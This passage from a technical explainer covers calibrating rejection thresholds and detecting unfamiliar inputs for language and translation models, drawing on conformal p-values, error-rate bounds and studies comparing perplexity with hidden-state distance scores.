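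The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new input comes from the same source as the 999 held-out inputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together. The new score is below the 10th lowest held-out score exactly when at most nine held-out scores are below it. It is then one of the 10 lowest of the 1,000, which has a probability of 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only reduce this probability, because the system accepts a score equal to the threshold.

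Nothing in this argument depends on the shape of the distribution or on how good the model is. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, write the same rule as a conformal p-value:

u(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores ≤ s(x)) / (n + 1)

Here s(x) is the score of the new output, and the system rejects the output when its p-value, u(x), is at most α. If four of the 999 held-out scores are at or below the new one, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This is the probability that a familiar input would rank this low, not the probability that the input is familiar.

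The guarantee covers every rejection of an in-distribution input, whether the output was good or bad, so at most 1% of in-distribution inputs have a good output rejected.

The guarantee doesn't cover how many unfamiliar inputs the threshold catches. If the score were random, the rule would still reject only 1% of familiar inputs, but it would also reject only 1% of unfamiliar ones. It could catch even fewer if the score ranked unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. The English-German translator that copied French sentences assigned higher probability to those copies than to its translations of ordinary news, so a valid 1% threshold might reject less than 1% of the French sentences.

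A better score can catch nearly all unfamiliar inputs under the same kind of guarantee. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) used an OOD score called ODIN with an image classifier and set the threshold to reject at most 5% of familiar CIFAR-10 photographs. That threshold flagged over 99% of a set of ImageNet pictures. Measuring this detection rate requires a test on unfamiliar inputs, and the result applies only to the kind of unfamiliar input tested.

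### Small samples in the tail

The 1% in the rank argument is an average over all the held-out sets that a developer might have collected. Any one set gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too loose. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the resulting rejection rate, assuming no ties:

rejection rate on familiar inputs ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

For a nominal rate of 1%, this formula gives the following ranges:

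| Held-out scores | Threshold | Range containing the middle 90% of true rejection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | lowest score | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 10th lowest | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 9,999 | 100th lowest | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The relative spread is roughly 1/√(nα), so precision depends on the number of held-out scores in the tail rather than on the total. With fewer than 99 held-out scores, ℓ is zero at α = 1% and the procedure can't set a threshold. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) placed a cut-off for translations at about the lowest 0.4% of 1.3 million held-out scores, so its sampling error is negligible.

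A developer who wants more assurance from a single held-out set can use a lower threshold, though this also lowers the detection rate. With 999 scores, taking the 6th lowest instead of the 10th keeps the true rate at or below 1% for 93% of held-out sets. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds for every α at once. With 1,000 held-out scores and 90% confidence, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038.

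### What belongs in the held-out set

A contaminated held-out set can raise or lower the threshold. If five of the 999 held-out samples are garbled inputs with the lowest scores, the tenth lowest score is only the fifth lowest among the clean ones. The average rejection rate on clean inputs falls to 0.5%, and the system accepts more of the garbled inputs it should reject. Guerreiro and colleagues took their held-out sentences from noisy translation data, so they first removed the poor pairs with a filtering tool.

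Copies of training samples raise the rejection rate, because the model scores them too high. If 500 of the 999 samples are copies and none of them scores near the bottom, the threshold is the 10th lowest of only the 499 scores from samples that aren't copies. The average rejection rate then doubles to 10/500, or 2%. This contamination breaks the guarantee and is easy to miss when a dataset contains near-duplicates.

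A threshold can also meet its target rejection rate overall while rejecting too many inputs from one task. Suppose 90% of a system's inputs are logic formulas with scores near zero, and 10% are arithmetic formulas with lower scores. A threshold set to reject 1% of all inputs could reject 10% of the arithmetic formulas and none of the logic formulas. Separate thresholds for each task, as in the formula solver, prevent this. The rank argument then applies within each task, but each task needs at least 99 held-out samples of its own for a 1% rate. Setting separate thresholds for groups of outputs of similar length would likewise remove much of the length bias in summed scores.

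### Repeated checks

As with long formulas, false rejections add up when a system stops at the first low score. If each of 50 independent checks falsely rejects 1% of good steps, the share of good runs that the system stops is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

If the checks are not independent, the share of good runs stopped can be anywhere from 1%, when the same runs fail every check, to 50%, when no run fails more than one. The checks also share a single threshold, so an unlucky held-out set affects all of them. With 999 held-out scores, the true rate at which each check rejects good runs could plausibly be 0.5% or 1.6%. Over 50 independent checks, 22% or 55% of good runs would then be stopped.

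One remedy is to divide the tolerated rate of false rejections by the number of checks. If each run has 50 checks and at most 1% of good runs may be stopped, each check may reject only 0.02% of good steps. Setting a threshold that strict requires at least 4,999 held-out scores.

A less demanding remedy is to treat each whole run as one sample. The developer completes each held-out run with the threshold switched off, records its lowest score, and sets the threshold at the required quantile of these scores. A new run stops exactly when its own lowest score falls below the threshold, so the rank argument applies to whole runs, however strongly the steps within a run depend on one another. For a 1% rate, 99 held-out runs are enough, although the sampling error is large with so few.

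When many inputs are tested separately, anyone reviewing the rejected ones may find that most are false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a threshold that rejects 1% of familiar inputs catches 50 of the unfamiliar ones. It also rejects about 99 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so about two thirds of the rejections are false alarms. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls this proportion. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and rejects the inputs with the k smallest.

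The p-values depend on one another because they all use the same held-out scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this dependence as the main difficulty in this setting. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini-Hochberg still keeps the average share of false alarms at or below α. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops simultaneous bounds on this share.

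Other standard methods fail, including Fisher's method, which combines many p-values to test whether a batch contains any unfamiliar inputs. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large samples with three new inputs per held-out score, the test raises a false alarm on 20.5% of ordinary batches when its nominal rate is 5%.

### A threshold for a target error rate

The third procedure requires labeled outputs, a maximum error rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. It returns a threshold, or reports that it can't find one. It relies on an upper bound on the error rate among accepted outputs.

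Suppose a threshold chosen in advance accepts 300 labeled outputs, all of them right. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were b, the probability of no errors in 300 outputs would be (1 − b)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

So 300 accepted outputs with no errors give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. For k errors among n accepted outputs, the exact bound is the b that solves

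Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. One error among the 300 raises it to 1.6%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, the observed error rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), but it is much looser when errors are rare. For 300 outputs without an error, it gives 7.1%.

Each bound is valid for one threshold. A developer who tries many and keeps the most permissive one that passes is more likely to end up with one that is too loose. If 20 thresholds are all too loose and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, at least one passes 64% of the time. Thresholds on the same score accept many of the same outputs, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

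Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a binary search to limit the number of thresholds they test. Their algorithm sorts m labeled samples by confidence and tests about log₂ m thresholds, each with an equal share of δ, so 5,000 samples require 13 tests. They applied it to a network that labeled CIFAR-10 photographs with 93.5% accuracy. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the test photographs, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

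Geifman and El-Yaniv state a failure probability of 0.1% for this result, but that figure doesn't match their formula. The threshold accepted about 3,911 calibration photographs with about 31 errors. They report an upper bound of 0.99% on the error rate, whereas the formula gives about 1.3%, even without a correction for the 13 tests. The error rate on the test photographs did meet the target, but a threshold with a 0.1% failure probability would have to accept fewer photographs.

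For each threshold, *Learn then Test* tests the null hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds α. The p-value is the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed if the true rate were exactly α. For 300 accepted outputs without an error and α = 1%, the p-value is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the threshold just passes at δ = 5%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues describe two ways to test several thresholds. The Bonferroni correction tests each of N thresholds at δ/N. Fixed-sequence testing starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The system then uses the last threshold that passed. Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction because it can return a threshold that is too loose only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

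The developer has to fix the order of the tests without looking at the calibration data. The starting threshold matters too. If it accepts only 50 outputs, its p-value is at least 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, so it would fail the test even if all 50 were correct, and the search would end immediately.

### Confidence-interval calibration on language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, July 2026) applied these bounds to question answering. Its method, confidence-interval calibration (CIC), picks the loosest threshold whose upper bound is at most α. CIC works with any score, but the main experiments used semantic entropy from ten sampled answers rather than sequence log-probability.

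They tested seven language models on CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which asks for free-form answers. They randomly split the questions into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table shows average results with the Clopper-Pearson bound for some of the models.

| Dataset and model | Error rate without abstaining | Target 10%: error rate | Target 10%: coverage | Target 5%: error rate | Target 5%: coverage | Target 5%: splits with no threshold |
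|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA, Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 5.5% | 4.1% | 86 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 8.6% | 51.7% | 3.8% | 23.8% | 34 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 9.0% | 93.7% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 0 |

With Hoeffding's bound and a 5% target, six of the seven models had no valid threshold on TriviaQA in any split.

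Some abstention is unavoidable when a model's overall error rate μ exceeds the target. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum:

share of inputs rejected ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

The formula assumes the ideal case, in which every rejected output is wrong. For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a 10% target, it gives a minimum rejection rate of 27%, but CIC rejected 87%. Most of the lost coverage therefore comes from a score that ranks this model's answers poorly and from a conservative bound. A better score could recover some of it.

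Dong and Shinnou's theorem doesn't cover their experiments. It requires a list of K thresholds fixed in advance, each tested at δ/K. In the experiments, they instead test every observed score as a threshold at the full δ and keep the loosest one that passes, even if stricter ones failed. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but their algorithm doesn't stop when a threshold fails, so the argument for that method doesn't apply.

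The guarantee limits how often a threshold's error rate exceeds the target, so an average error rate below the target is also weak evidence that the guarantee holds. LLaMA-3.1-8B's error rate on CommonsenseQA averaged 9.0% across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the error rates are roughly normally distributed, about one split in ten exceeded the 10% target, partly because of noise in the test half.

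For Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, only 14 of 100 splits produced a threshold, and the average error rate in those splits was 5.5%. When a target is barely achievable, a threshold passes mainly if the calibration half happens to contain few errors, so the thresholds that pass tend to be too loose. Even a correctly proved guarantee allows this, because every split without a threshold counts as a success.

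Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proved that a similar shortcut can fail even if all the data come from one unchanging source. They examined a method that takes the loosest threshold satisfying

errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted outputs

and constructed an exact counterexample in which the true error rate exceeds α. The trouble is that the left side can catch up with the right side and fall behind again as the threshold loosens, so the loosest passing threshold may owe its place to a lucky run of correct answers.

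Wang and colleagues' remedy starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe, then loosens it by a limited number of observed scores. Suppose the safe threshold accepts 40% of inputs with a 5% error rate, the target is 10%, and there are 1,000 calibration answers. One of their formulas then lets the threshold accept at most 20 more answers, raising the total from about 400 to about 420. The method usefully increased coverage in experiments on three question-answering datasets, but it was conservative when the safety margin was small. Its guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets.

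### Exchangeability and shifted inputs

The guarantees for held-out quantiles and target error rates assume that the known data resemble the data the generator meets in use. The rank argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the known and new samples would not change their joint distribution. Independent samples from one source are exchangeable. Ten questions about the same document are usually not exchangeable with a question about a new document, so a developer should hold out whole documents.

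A shift in the inputs affects the two guarantees differently. The limit on rejections applies only to familiar inputs, and it still holds for them when unfamiliar ones arrive. But if the familiar inputs themselves drift, for example because users start to write longer questions, a new score is no longer equally likely to take every rank, and the true rejection rate can be far from 1%.

A certified error rate is more fragile because it describes the accepted outputs as a whole. Suppose calibration data give an error rate of 2%, and then a fifth of the accepted outputs come from a new source with an error rate of 15%. The overall rate becomes 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%. The certificate therefore no longer holds when inputs come from a new source, which is the situation an OOD threshold is supposed to handle.

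Kotte tested this on language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using several scores that included negative log-likelihood. A fixed threshold calibrated on one dataset missed its target error rate on 14 of 16 transfers to another dataset where the model's overall error rate exceeded the target. An adaptive threshold failed on 14 of 16 as well, at all seven step sizes. It follows the rule

λ_t = λ_{t−1} + γ(α − e_t)

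where λ is the threshold, γ the step size and e_t the error on the latest input, counted as zero if the system abstained. At best, this rule controls errors per input rather than per answer. A system that answers half its inputs and makes errors on 10% of all inputs is wrong in 20% of its answers.

The rule as printed also lowers the threshold after an error, which makes the system accept more. If the experiments used it in that form, their failures are weak evidence about adaptive thresholds in general. Kotte reports that adaptation did help when the shift was gradual, cutting the rate of missed targets from 60% to 4% in one test of shift over time. A separate monitor that received the correct answer for every input, including rejected ones, correctly certified none of the 16 transfers.

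Deployed systems rarely get such complete feedback. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies updating the threshold with partial feedback. In its experiments, the questions given to GPT-5.4 and LLaMA-3.1-8B switch between two trivia datasets, once or repeatedly.

Another approach is to calibrate on several kinds of data from the start. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small language models that choose from a numbered list of options. The study trained a risk score on the models' probabilities and some other signals, then used *Learn then Test* to certify thresholds on familiar data plus two deliberately different datasets. On other shifted data, the risk exceeded the 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with this score, compared with 5 to 15 when the maximum probability was used with the same certification.

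Saeed and colleagues left the distance from familiar data out of the risk score because it predicted errors on some shifted datasets but not on others. They used it instead to select between thresholds, but this made little difference. Choosing an option is an easier case than writing text. They also note that no guarantee is possible for shifts absent from the calibration data.

Evidence from longer outputs is more encouraging but limited. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) sets thresholds for the factual accuracy of long answers on one benchmark, LongFact, and applies them to another, FactScore. Error rates stayed broadly in line with their targets, although the trade-off between risk and coverage was worse than on LongFact. Both benchmarks test factual writing, so the shift between them was mild.

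Reweighting the old calibration data may help when a developer has only unlabeled inputs from the new source. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this method's sets of candidate answers contained the right answer more reliably than the standard method's. Reweighting adds no new examples, so it helps little with an input unlike any in the calibration data.

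## Tests as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Held-out scores can't show how well a system detects unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues tested detection directly for a summarizer and a translator, using perplexity as the score. Perplexity rises as the length-normalized log-probability falls, so both measures rank outputs the same way.

The summarizer was PEGASUS, a pretrained model, fine-tuned on BBC articles with short summaries. It was then tested on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, articles from 38 news publications (the Newsroom dataset), personal stories from Reddit, forum discussions and casual dialogues. The translator was a smaller transformer trained on WMT15, a standard English-French dataset. It was tested on other news, legal and medical texts, the Koran, software texts, film subtitles and Reddit comments.

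### Perplexity on summaries and translations

Unfamiliar inputs are the positive class for every AUROC here. The other rows of the table show alternatives that Ren and colleagues propose or compare.

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | Forums | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis distance, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
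| Relative distance, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Perplexity works fairly well on Reddit stories and dialogues, which are very different from BBC news. On CNN and Daily Mail articles it does worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5. In 58% of pairs, the summarizer was more confident about the CNN or Daily Mail article than about the BBC one. Rejecting confident outputs instead would raise the AUROC on these articles to 0.576 but lower it to 0.091 on Reddit stories. A developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't tell which rule to use.

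Running the summarizer ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and averaging the perplexities, improved detection on every dataset. But it raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles to only 0.497, and it takes ten times as much computation.

The translation results were worse. Perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 on all nine test sets. The table below shows seven of them, with two alternative figures for each. The last column gives the translations' BLEURT score, an automatic measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1 and tracks human judgments fairly well.

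| Text | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, relative distance of input | Translation quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out familiar text | – | – | 0.674 |
| 2014 news | 0.570 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Legal | 0.392 | 0.389 | 0.781 |
| Medical | 0.363 | 0.840 | 0.643 |
| Software | 0.343 | 0.959 | 0.588 |
| Reddit comments | 0.633 | 0.943 | 0.565 |
| Subtitles | 0.359 | 0.969 | 0.552 |
| Koran | 0.657 | 0.957 | 0.491 |

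The results for software texts and subtitles are the most worrying. The translator did worse on them than on familiar text, yet its confidence score was usually higher. A threshold on that score would fail to flag either the unfamiliar inputs or the drop in quality.

### Measuring distance from the training data

Ren and colleagues' alternative ignores the token probabilities and uses the network's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that it computes for each token on the way to its output. It takes five steps:

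1. Average the final-layer hidden states over all tokens of the input, which gives one vector z per text.
2. Compute this vector for many training inputs (10,000 for the summarizer) and fit a Gaussian to them, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
3. Fit a second Gaussian to the vectors of a broad background collection, such as general web pages.
4. For a new input, compute the Mahalanobis distance to each Gaussian.
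5. Subtract the background distance from the training distance.

The Mahalanobis distance, in the squared form that they use, is

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

It counts a deviation for less in directions where the training vectors vary a lot. If there were only one dimension, it would be the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. The result of the last step is the relative Mahalanobis distance:

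RMD(z) = MD_training(z) − MD_background(z)

Suppose an oddly written BBC article has a distance of 900 from the BBC Gaussian and 950 from the background, while a CNN article has distances of 880 and 850. By plain distance, the BBC article is less familiar than the CNN article, which is the wrong order. The relative distances, −50 for the BBC article and 30 for the CNN article, give the right order because the odd writing raises both of the BBC article's distances and the subtraction cancels the effect. For Gaussians, the relative distance is a log-likelihood ratio multiplied by −2, plus a constant, so this is the same remedy that worked for DNA sequences, applied to hidden states instead of raw inputs.

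The same steps work for outputs. Ren and colleagues fit the training Gaussian to human-written reference summaries and the background Gaussian to summaries that the model wrote for web pages, so they didn't need reference summaries of those pages. The background also includes the model's typical failures on unfamiliar text, so a bad summary is closer to it.

The relative distance had an AUROC above 0.95 on every summarization test when computed from outputs, and about 0.8 or more on every translation test except legal text when computed from inputs. A simple classifier trained to tell the two sets of vectors apart did about as well, but it scored news from other publishers about the same as Reddit stories. The relative distance scored that news between the training data and the Reddit stories, which is more useful to a developer who wants to accept inputs that differ only slightly from the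 training data.

These scores have an advantage over perplexity because they use background data that someone had to choose. The choice mattered little for translation, where replacing one web collection with another gave similar results. Plain Mahalanobis distance uses no background data and still reached 0.944 on CNN and Daily Mail outputs, compared with 0.424 for perplexity.

### Legal text: a new source and good translations

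None of the methods detected the legal texts. The methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.355 to 0.511, so most rated legal text as more familiar than held-out sentences from the training source. The translations of legal text were the best, with a quality of 0.781 compared with 0.674 for familiar text.

This may be because the legal texts closely resembled the training data, even though they came from a different dataset. Of the distinct words in the legal sample, 48.8% also appeared in the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out familiar sample. When Ren and colleagues included phrases of up to four words, legal text had the second-highest overlap, just behind the familiar sample.

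The detectors failed completely if "unfamiliar" means "from another dataset". If it means "unlike the training data", the label was probably wrong and the detectors were right. Either way, a user who rejected these texts would have discarded the translator's best output.

The CNN and Daily Mail articles are a milder example. Human raters scored 100 summaries from each of four datasets, and Ren and colleagues rescaled the ratings to a maximum of 1. The average rating was 0.698 for BBC summaries, 0.624 for CNN and Daily Mail, 0.450 for Reddit and 0.376 for dialogue. A detector that rejected every CNN and Daily Mail article would score perfectly on the first test but discard many summaries nearly as good as the familiar ones.

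### Combining perplexity with distance

Ren and colleagues next asked how well perplexity predicts the human ratings within each dataset. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation. The signs below are set so that a positive value means the score works as intended.

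| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit stories | Dialogues | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Both, by percentile | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

Without ties, a τ of 0.256 means that perplexity orders 63% of pairs of summaries correctly, and 0.068 means 53%. So its ranking was close to chance on unfamiliar inputs, where a user needs it most. But with only 100 summaries per dataset, each τ has a standard error of about 0.07, and the fall from 0.256 to 0.068 is only about two standard errors of the difference.

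The translation results, based on 1,000 sentences per dataset, show a milder decline. The τ between perplexity and BLEURT was 0.309 on familiar text and between 0.22 and 0.23 on medical texts, the Koran, software texts and subtitles, but it rose to 0.389 on legal text. Perplexity could therefore still be used to separate better from worse translations within a domain, even where it couldn't be used to distinguish the domain from the training data.

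In the table, perplexity is useful on familiar inputs but less so on unfamiliar ones. The distance shows nearly the opposite pattern, as it is much more useful for dialogue summaries than for BBC summaries, where it helps little. Ren and colleagues link this to two kinds of uncertainty, with perplexity reflecting ambiguity and distance reflecting a lack of training data.

The combined score is the sum of a summary's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance. Suppose one summary has a higher perplexity than 40% of the others and a greater distance than 90%, for a total of 130. Another summary has ranks of 70 and 30, for a total of 100. The system rejects the first summary before the second, although its perplexity is lower. Percentiles put the scores on a common scale without any training. A linear regression fitted to automatic quality scores did about equally well, with an overall τ of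 0.422.

The method catches failures like those on two CNN and Daily Mail articles, which had some of the worst combined scores. One article is about a man who fled from police into a creek in his underwear, and the other is about a potato crisp shaped like a skull. The summarizer wrote "All images are copyrighted" for both, and both summaries got the lowest possible rating.

For selective generation, Ren and colleagues plot the average quality of the accepted outputs against the share of outputs rejected, which gives a risk-coverage curve with quality in place of errors. The combined score gave the highest quality at almost every rejection rate in both summarization and translation. In summarization, it rejected Reddit stories and dialogues first, and rejected almost none of the BBC and CNN/Daily Mail articles until it had rejected about 30% of all inputs. In translation, it rejected legal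 text last.

The gain was modest when averaged over all rejection rates. The area under the curve rose from 0.458 with perplexity to 0.478 with the combined score for summaries, and from 0.627 to 0.647 for translations. The tests also favor the combined score, because three quarters of the rated summaries came from unfamiliar sources. On BBC articles alone, the combined score did no better than perplexity, so a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs would gain little from it.

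### A rerun with different results for translation

In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated most of these tests with newly trained detectors and a new translator. The table compares perplexity's AUROCs in the original and repeated tests.

| Task and text | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Summaries, Newsroom | 0.67 | 0.53 |
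| Summaries, Reddit stories | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Summaries, dialogues | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Translation, software | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Translation, subtitles | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Translation, medical | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Translation, legal | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Translation, Koran | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The summarization results are similar, and perplexity was again the weakest score. In translation, perplexity went from worse than guessing to better than the plain Mahalanobis distance on average (0.72 against 0.71). Hofmann and colleagues attribute the difference between the two tasks to ambiguity. A translator has few choices for an English sentence, so low confidence is informative, whereas an article has many acceptable summaries.

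That is plausible, but it can't explain why the earlier translator gave the opposite result on software texts, with the same language pair, type of network and training dataset. Ren and colleagues trained for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained for 100,000 with a different optimizer. Longer training may have made the earlier translator overconfident, though this is a guess. An AUROC measured on one translator is a poor predictor of another's, even when the two look nearly identical.

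Hofmann and colleagues also report results at a realistic threshold, one that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. For perplexity, that threshold also accepted 78% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, 47% of the dialogues and, despite an AUROC of 0.91, 45% of the software texts.

The threshold rejected 22% of CNN and Daily Mail articles and only 5% of BBC articles, even though the AUROC was below 0.5. The summarizer was usually more confident about CNN and Daily Mail articles, but very low scores were also more common among them. AUROC averages over all thresholds, which obscures this difference at the low end. A developer who intends to reject only the lowest few percent should therefore look directly at that end of the ranking.

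AP-OOD changes how the distance method combines tokens, because averaging them can hide what is unusual about a text. Suppose each familiar text has two tokens, with hidden states near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and each unfamiliar text has two tokens, with hidden states near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). All of these texts average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the familiar texts from the unfamiliar ones.

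The Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions w_j. AP-OOD learns these directions from familiar texts and, for each one, uses a weighted average of the tokens:

d² = Σ_j (w_j · z̄_j − w_j · μ_j)²

Here z̄_j is the weighted average for the new text, and μ_j is the same kind of average over the training data. A softmax gives more weight to tokens that point along w_j. If all weights are equal, the formula reduces to the ordinary distance.

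At the threshold that accepts 95% of BBC articles, AP-OOD accepted an average of 4.7% of unfamiliar inputs to the summarizer, while perplexity accepted 63%. In translation, the best version of AP-OOD still accepted 70%, and perplexity accepted 77%. This may be because single sentences contain too little evidence of where they came from.

### A weak detector that was the best filter

Computing distances requires the network's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet often withhold. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, therefore looked for better ways to use the output probabilities alone. Their scores use the whole probability distribution at each step instead of only the probability of the chosen token. One measures how far each distribution is from uniform and averages this over the output. Another averages the distributions themselves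 and finds the closest match among reference outputs for familiar inputs.

Darrin and colleagues tested translation models on unfamiliar domains and on closely related languages, such as Catalan text given to a Spanish model. Length-normalized log-probability was among the weakest detectors of these inputs. They also used BLEU to measure the quality of the translations that each detector accepted, with every threshold set to reject about 20% of familiar inputs.

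| Score | AUROC, new language | AUROC, new domain | Unfamiliar inputs rejected | BLEU of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 0% | 48.1 |
| Length-normalized log-probability | 0.78 | 0.73 | 44% | 55.3 |
| RAINPROOF, distance from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 62% | 54.8 |
| RAINPROOF, closest reference | 0.88 | 0.86 | 60% | 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 61% | 50.3 |

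Log-probability rejected the fewest unfamiliar inputs of the four scores, and the translations it kept were the best. The comparison is not quite equal, because Darrin and colleagues fine-tuned the translator further for the log-probability score to make it a strong baseline. Even so, the gap between log-probability and the Mahalanobis distance is large.

The difference comes from the new domains. Without a filter, translations from new domains scored 43.3, not far below the 46.9 for familiar ones, so there was little to gain from rejecting them wholesale. The closest-reference score rejected 63% of them, and those it kept scored only 37.4, so it had discarded the better translations. Log-probability rejected 24%, and those it kept scored 47.5.

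Darrin and colleagues nevertheless warn against log-probability because, by one of their three quality measures, BERTScore, a higher value went with better translations on familiar inputs but worse ones on unfamiliar inputs. The correlation falls from 0.25 to −0.23. On unfamiliar inputs, the correlation is close to zero with BLEU and still positive, at 0.23, with COMET. Their filtering results also count against the warning.

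Log-probability detected unfamiliar inputs less well in dialogue. When a booking assistant received other kinds of conversation, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.86 for RAINPROOF's closest-reference version.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Many specialized language models are fine-tuned versions of a general one, so the developer already has two models to compare. In Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, the score for a text x is the difference between its two log-likelihoods:

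score = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

A high score means that x is more probable under the base model than under the fine-tuned model, so x is probably unlike the fine-tuning data. The base model serves as the background model from earlier likelihood ratios and needs no special training.

The baseline in these tests was the log-likelihood of the input text, not of an output. In one case, with Llama 2 models fine-tuned on newsgroup posts, its AUROC for detecting sentences from film reviews was 0.008, so the film reviews nearly always had a higher likelihood than the newsgroup posts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to length, because the newsgroup posts are much longer. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 in the same test.

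The ratio removes the effect of length. In an invented example, a 300-token newsgroup post might have a log-likelihood of −900 under the fine-tuned model and −1,000 under the base model, while a ten-token film review might have −60 and −45. The fine-tuned model alone gives the post a far lower likelihood, but subtracting its log-likelihood from the base model's gives scores of −100 for the post and 15 for the review. Dividing by length might also have corrected much of the baseline's error, so the contrast between 0.008 and 1.000 may overstate what the base model contributes.

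On tests where the familiar and unfamiliar texts were similar requests to an assistant, plain likelihood did much better, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.97, though the ratio still scored higher. On spam text messages, plain likelihood scored higher, at 0.96 against 0.87 for the ratio. Spammers often misspell words on purpose, and both models give such words low probability, so subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the evidence.

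Short questions carry too little information for either approach. Zhang and colleagues therefore let MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, answer each question q first, and then compute the ratio for its answer a:

score = log p_base(a|q) − log p_fine-tuned(a|q)

The second term is the sequence log-probability that a threshold would ordinarily use. The first term corrects it for the answer's probability under the general model. For telling general-knowledge questions from mathematics problems, this ratio had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.75 on two question sets and about 0.99 on a third. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC as low as 0.05.

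In some of Zhang and colleagues' examples, MetaMath gave a sensible answer to an everyday question, and the ratio flagged it. They count these as successes because the questions had nothing to do with mathematics. A system that rejected outputs on this basis would discard good answers along with bad ones.

### Short mathematical answers

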